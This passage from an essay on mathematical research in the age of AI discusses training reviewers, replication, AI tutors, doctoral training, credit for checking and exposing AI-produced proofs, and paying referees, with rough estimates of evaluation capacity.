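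Some evidence suggests that reviewers can be taught to find errors, though the effect was modest. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter et al., 2004) reports a randomised trial with about 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Some attended a one-day workshop, some studied a training package at home and the rest got no training. When they reviewed a paper with nine major planted errors, trained reviewers found about three on average and untrained reviewers about two. Reviewers who had used the home package also wrote slightly better reviews overall, but that advantage had faded six months later.

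The trial's results are a problem for both sides. A day of instruction did not make anyone an excellent reviewer, but the untrained reviewers, who were working researchers and had learned to judge by producing research, missed most of the errors. Learning by producing may be a good way to train judges only compared with the very little direct training that anyone has tried.

Replicating published papers gives students practice in spotting professionals' mistakes and shows the field which results to trust. The Institute for Replication organises one-day "replication games", in which teams of economists and political scientists, from graduate students to professors, try to reproduce published results. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) covers 110 papers that such teams and others examined, and reports coding errors in about a quarter of them.

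AI tutors may help too, if they make the student do the judging. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI system evaluated and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect, although comforting someone is a very different skill from refereeing. *AI Cosmos* (2026) tested a more elaborate AI learning system. People learned 0.56 standard deviations more with it than with a plain assistant, but it had no clear advantage over an AI model acting as a teacher. The study tested learning only immediately afterwards, so it is unclear how much people retained.

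Students also need to know what to do with criticism. Fan cites a semester-long trial in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback on their work. The odds of revising were roughly three times as high for students who got specific directions as for those who got only prompts to reflect. A beginner told to "check whether your argument is sound" may not know where to look.

These methods are harder to use for teaching students to judge importance, because the right answer may not be known for years. A teacher could give students papers from 2005 and ask which ones other researchers later built on, but students may recognise the famous ones, and what mattered then may be a poor guide to what will matter now. Spending a few years choosing problems and dealing with the results still seems hard to replace as a way to learn this skill.

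Mathematicians who have written about doctoral training mostly want to keep independent research and add to it. Tao would restrict AI "quite tightly" in the training of young mathematicians. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, suggests that students explicitly defend their definitions, their examples, the structure of their proofs and any work they did with AI. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a doctorate as an apprenticeship in looking after the subject, and counts recognising when someone else's judgement is better than one's own among its skills. The trials of hints and explanations suggest that a student could reasonably try a problem alone, then ask an AI tutor for hints or criticism, and finally explain the result to a person without help.

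### Why checking earns so little

A mathematician who spends forty hours checking someone else's proof loses that time for her own work. The author will thank her as an anonymous referee if she finds an error, but if she finds none, the author gets a publication and she can show a promotion committee only that she reviews for the journal. Tao writes that editors and referees do this work "voluntarily and largely without credit", and that colleagues regard it as less prestigious than proving theorems.

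This arrangement made more sense when proofs were rare. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, observe that careers, prizes and doctoral programmes developed around rewarding proofs. Employers could also learn something about a person from their publications. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, agrees with the emerging view that journals should judge a paper's mathematics and ignore how much of it AI wrote. But he points out that hiring, tenure and prize committees have relied on journals to identify good mathematicians. If journals stop doing this, the committees will have to do it themselves.

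### What the Harvard summit proposed

The mathematicians who met at Harvard in October made the most detailed proposals so far. In their report, published by Harvard CMSA, they say the profession must move away from giving the most credit to whoever proves a result first, especially if an AI tool could produce the argument with little work. Turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics would count as an important contribution. Partial progress on a problem would count as one too, even if an AI system later solved all of it, so a student would still get credit for her work if a model solved her thesis problem in her third year.

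The report recommends that departments include these contributions in their hiring and promotion criteria and consider them when admitting graduate students. Applicants might submit explanatory videos or statements about how they communicate mathematics, and recommendation letters should describe the wider range of work. For now, departments could accept research statements that omit future plans. The report also recommends that universities and funders give priority to training and supporting students and early-career mathematicians. It acknowledges that many of these changes may temporarily add to faculty workload.

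Giving credit for exposition would indirectly add evaluation capacity, because writing a good explanation of a proof requires working through it, and someone who does so will probably notice a gap or a missing citation. The summit's list of work that deserves credit also includes formalisation and contributions to shared projects. It does not name refereeing, although a generous committee could count that as community leadership. This omission is a weakness because wrong claims still need refereeing, even though they will never need an exposition.

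Other proposals concern how to tell who has good judgement. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination, and to stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. Tao similarly said at a Stanford symposium that the right measure of a proof is whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers*, 2026). Schaffner and Torgler (2026), in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, would ask researchers how they respond to changed assumptions, contrary evidence and failed replications. Because AI can write a plausible defence of almost anything, they also want records, kept during the research, of the choices a researcher made and the alternatives she rejected.

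These methods are probably better than counting papers, but like Mirończuk's live questioning of authors, they take up experts' time and can favour fluent speakers. Three examiners spending two hours with each of twenty candidates would use 120 hours, enough to check three of the illustrative forty-hour manuscripts. That seems a reasonable use of time when the job is permanent and a mistake can last thirty years.

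### Paying for reviews

Paying reviewers could work faster than changes in prestige. In 2024 the journal *Critical Care Medicine* offered $250 to some of the people it invited to review. About 53% of them accepted, compared with 48% of those offered nothing, and they delivered their reviews about a day sooner, with much the same quality. The improvement was small for the price, and science as a whole gained less than the journal did if some of those reviewers turned down unpaid reviews elsewhere.

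Larger payments could fund longer stretches of time. VietNamNet reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised $15 million to a fund that supports mathematicians. At $100 an hour, this would pay for 150,000 hours, ten times what the October release would need at forty hours for each group of results. But the fund has other purposes too, and universities would have to free up the hours by releasing professors from teaching or hiring postdoctoral researchers mainly to check and explain results.

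If a department bases pay or credit on the number of reviews, some people will produce more of them, and a chatbot can write one in a minute. A better scheme would reward accurate reviews, which the department could identify by having a second expert repeat a small random sample. It would also pay as much for a careful confirmation as for finding an error, because paying more for errors would give reviewers a reason to invent them.

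### How soon each change could help

Suppose a field has 100 experienced evaluators who each spend 80 hours a year refereeing. Their 8,000 hours are enough for 200 checks of 40 hours each. If each of them gave 40 more hours a year in return for better credit, the field could do 100 more checks. A payment that raised their total effort by a tenth, roughly the most to expect based on the *Critical Care Medicine* figures, would add 20 checks a year. Training ten more doctoral students would also add 20 a year if they all stayed in the field, but not until the mid-2030s.

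Departments can change how they give credit within one hiring season, but people will believe the change only after they see someone get a job because of it. That could take several years, and a young researcher who spends 2027 checking proofs takes a risk if hiring committees in 2030 still judge candidates by the theorems they have proved. Senior professors with permanent posts can take up checking first because they risk less. Funding for replication and paid checking could produce results within months, wherever qualified people have time to do the work.

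The most useful early step may be to pay doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to check and explain important AI results under an expert's supervision, and to let them count the published explanations towards a thesis or job application. This would get more results checked now and train people to check them better later. It would work better for results that a student can follow after a few months' reading than for the 1,147 pages on Yang–Mills theory. Students would still need to work on their own problems, because judging what is worth studying also takes practice.

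Some people who entered mathematics to discover things may not stay to explain what a machine discovered, even if a committee gives them full credit for the explanation. The Indian news site Aaj Tak reports that about 76% of the young mathematicians in the MIT survey said AI had made them less keen to work on hard problems. About as many said they would not be happy if AI solved a problem they had worked on for months or years.
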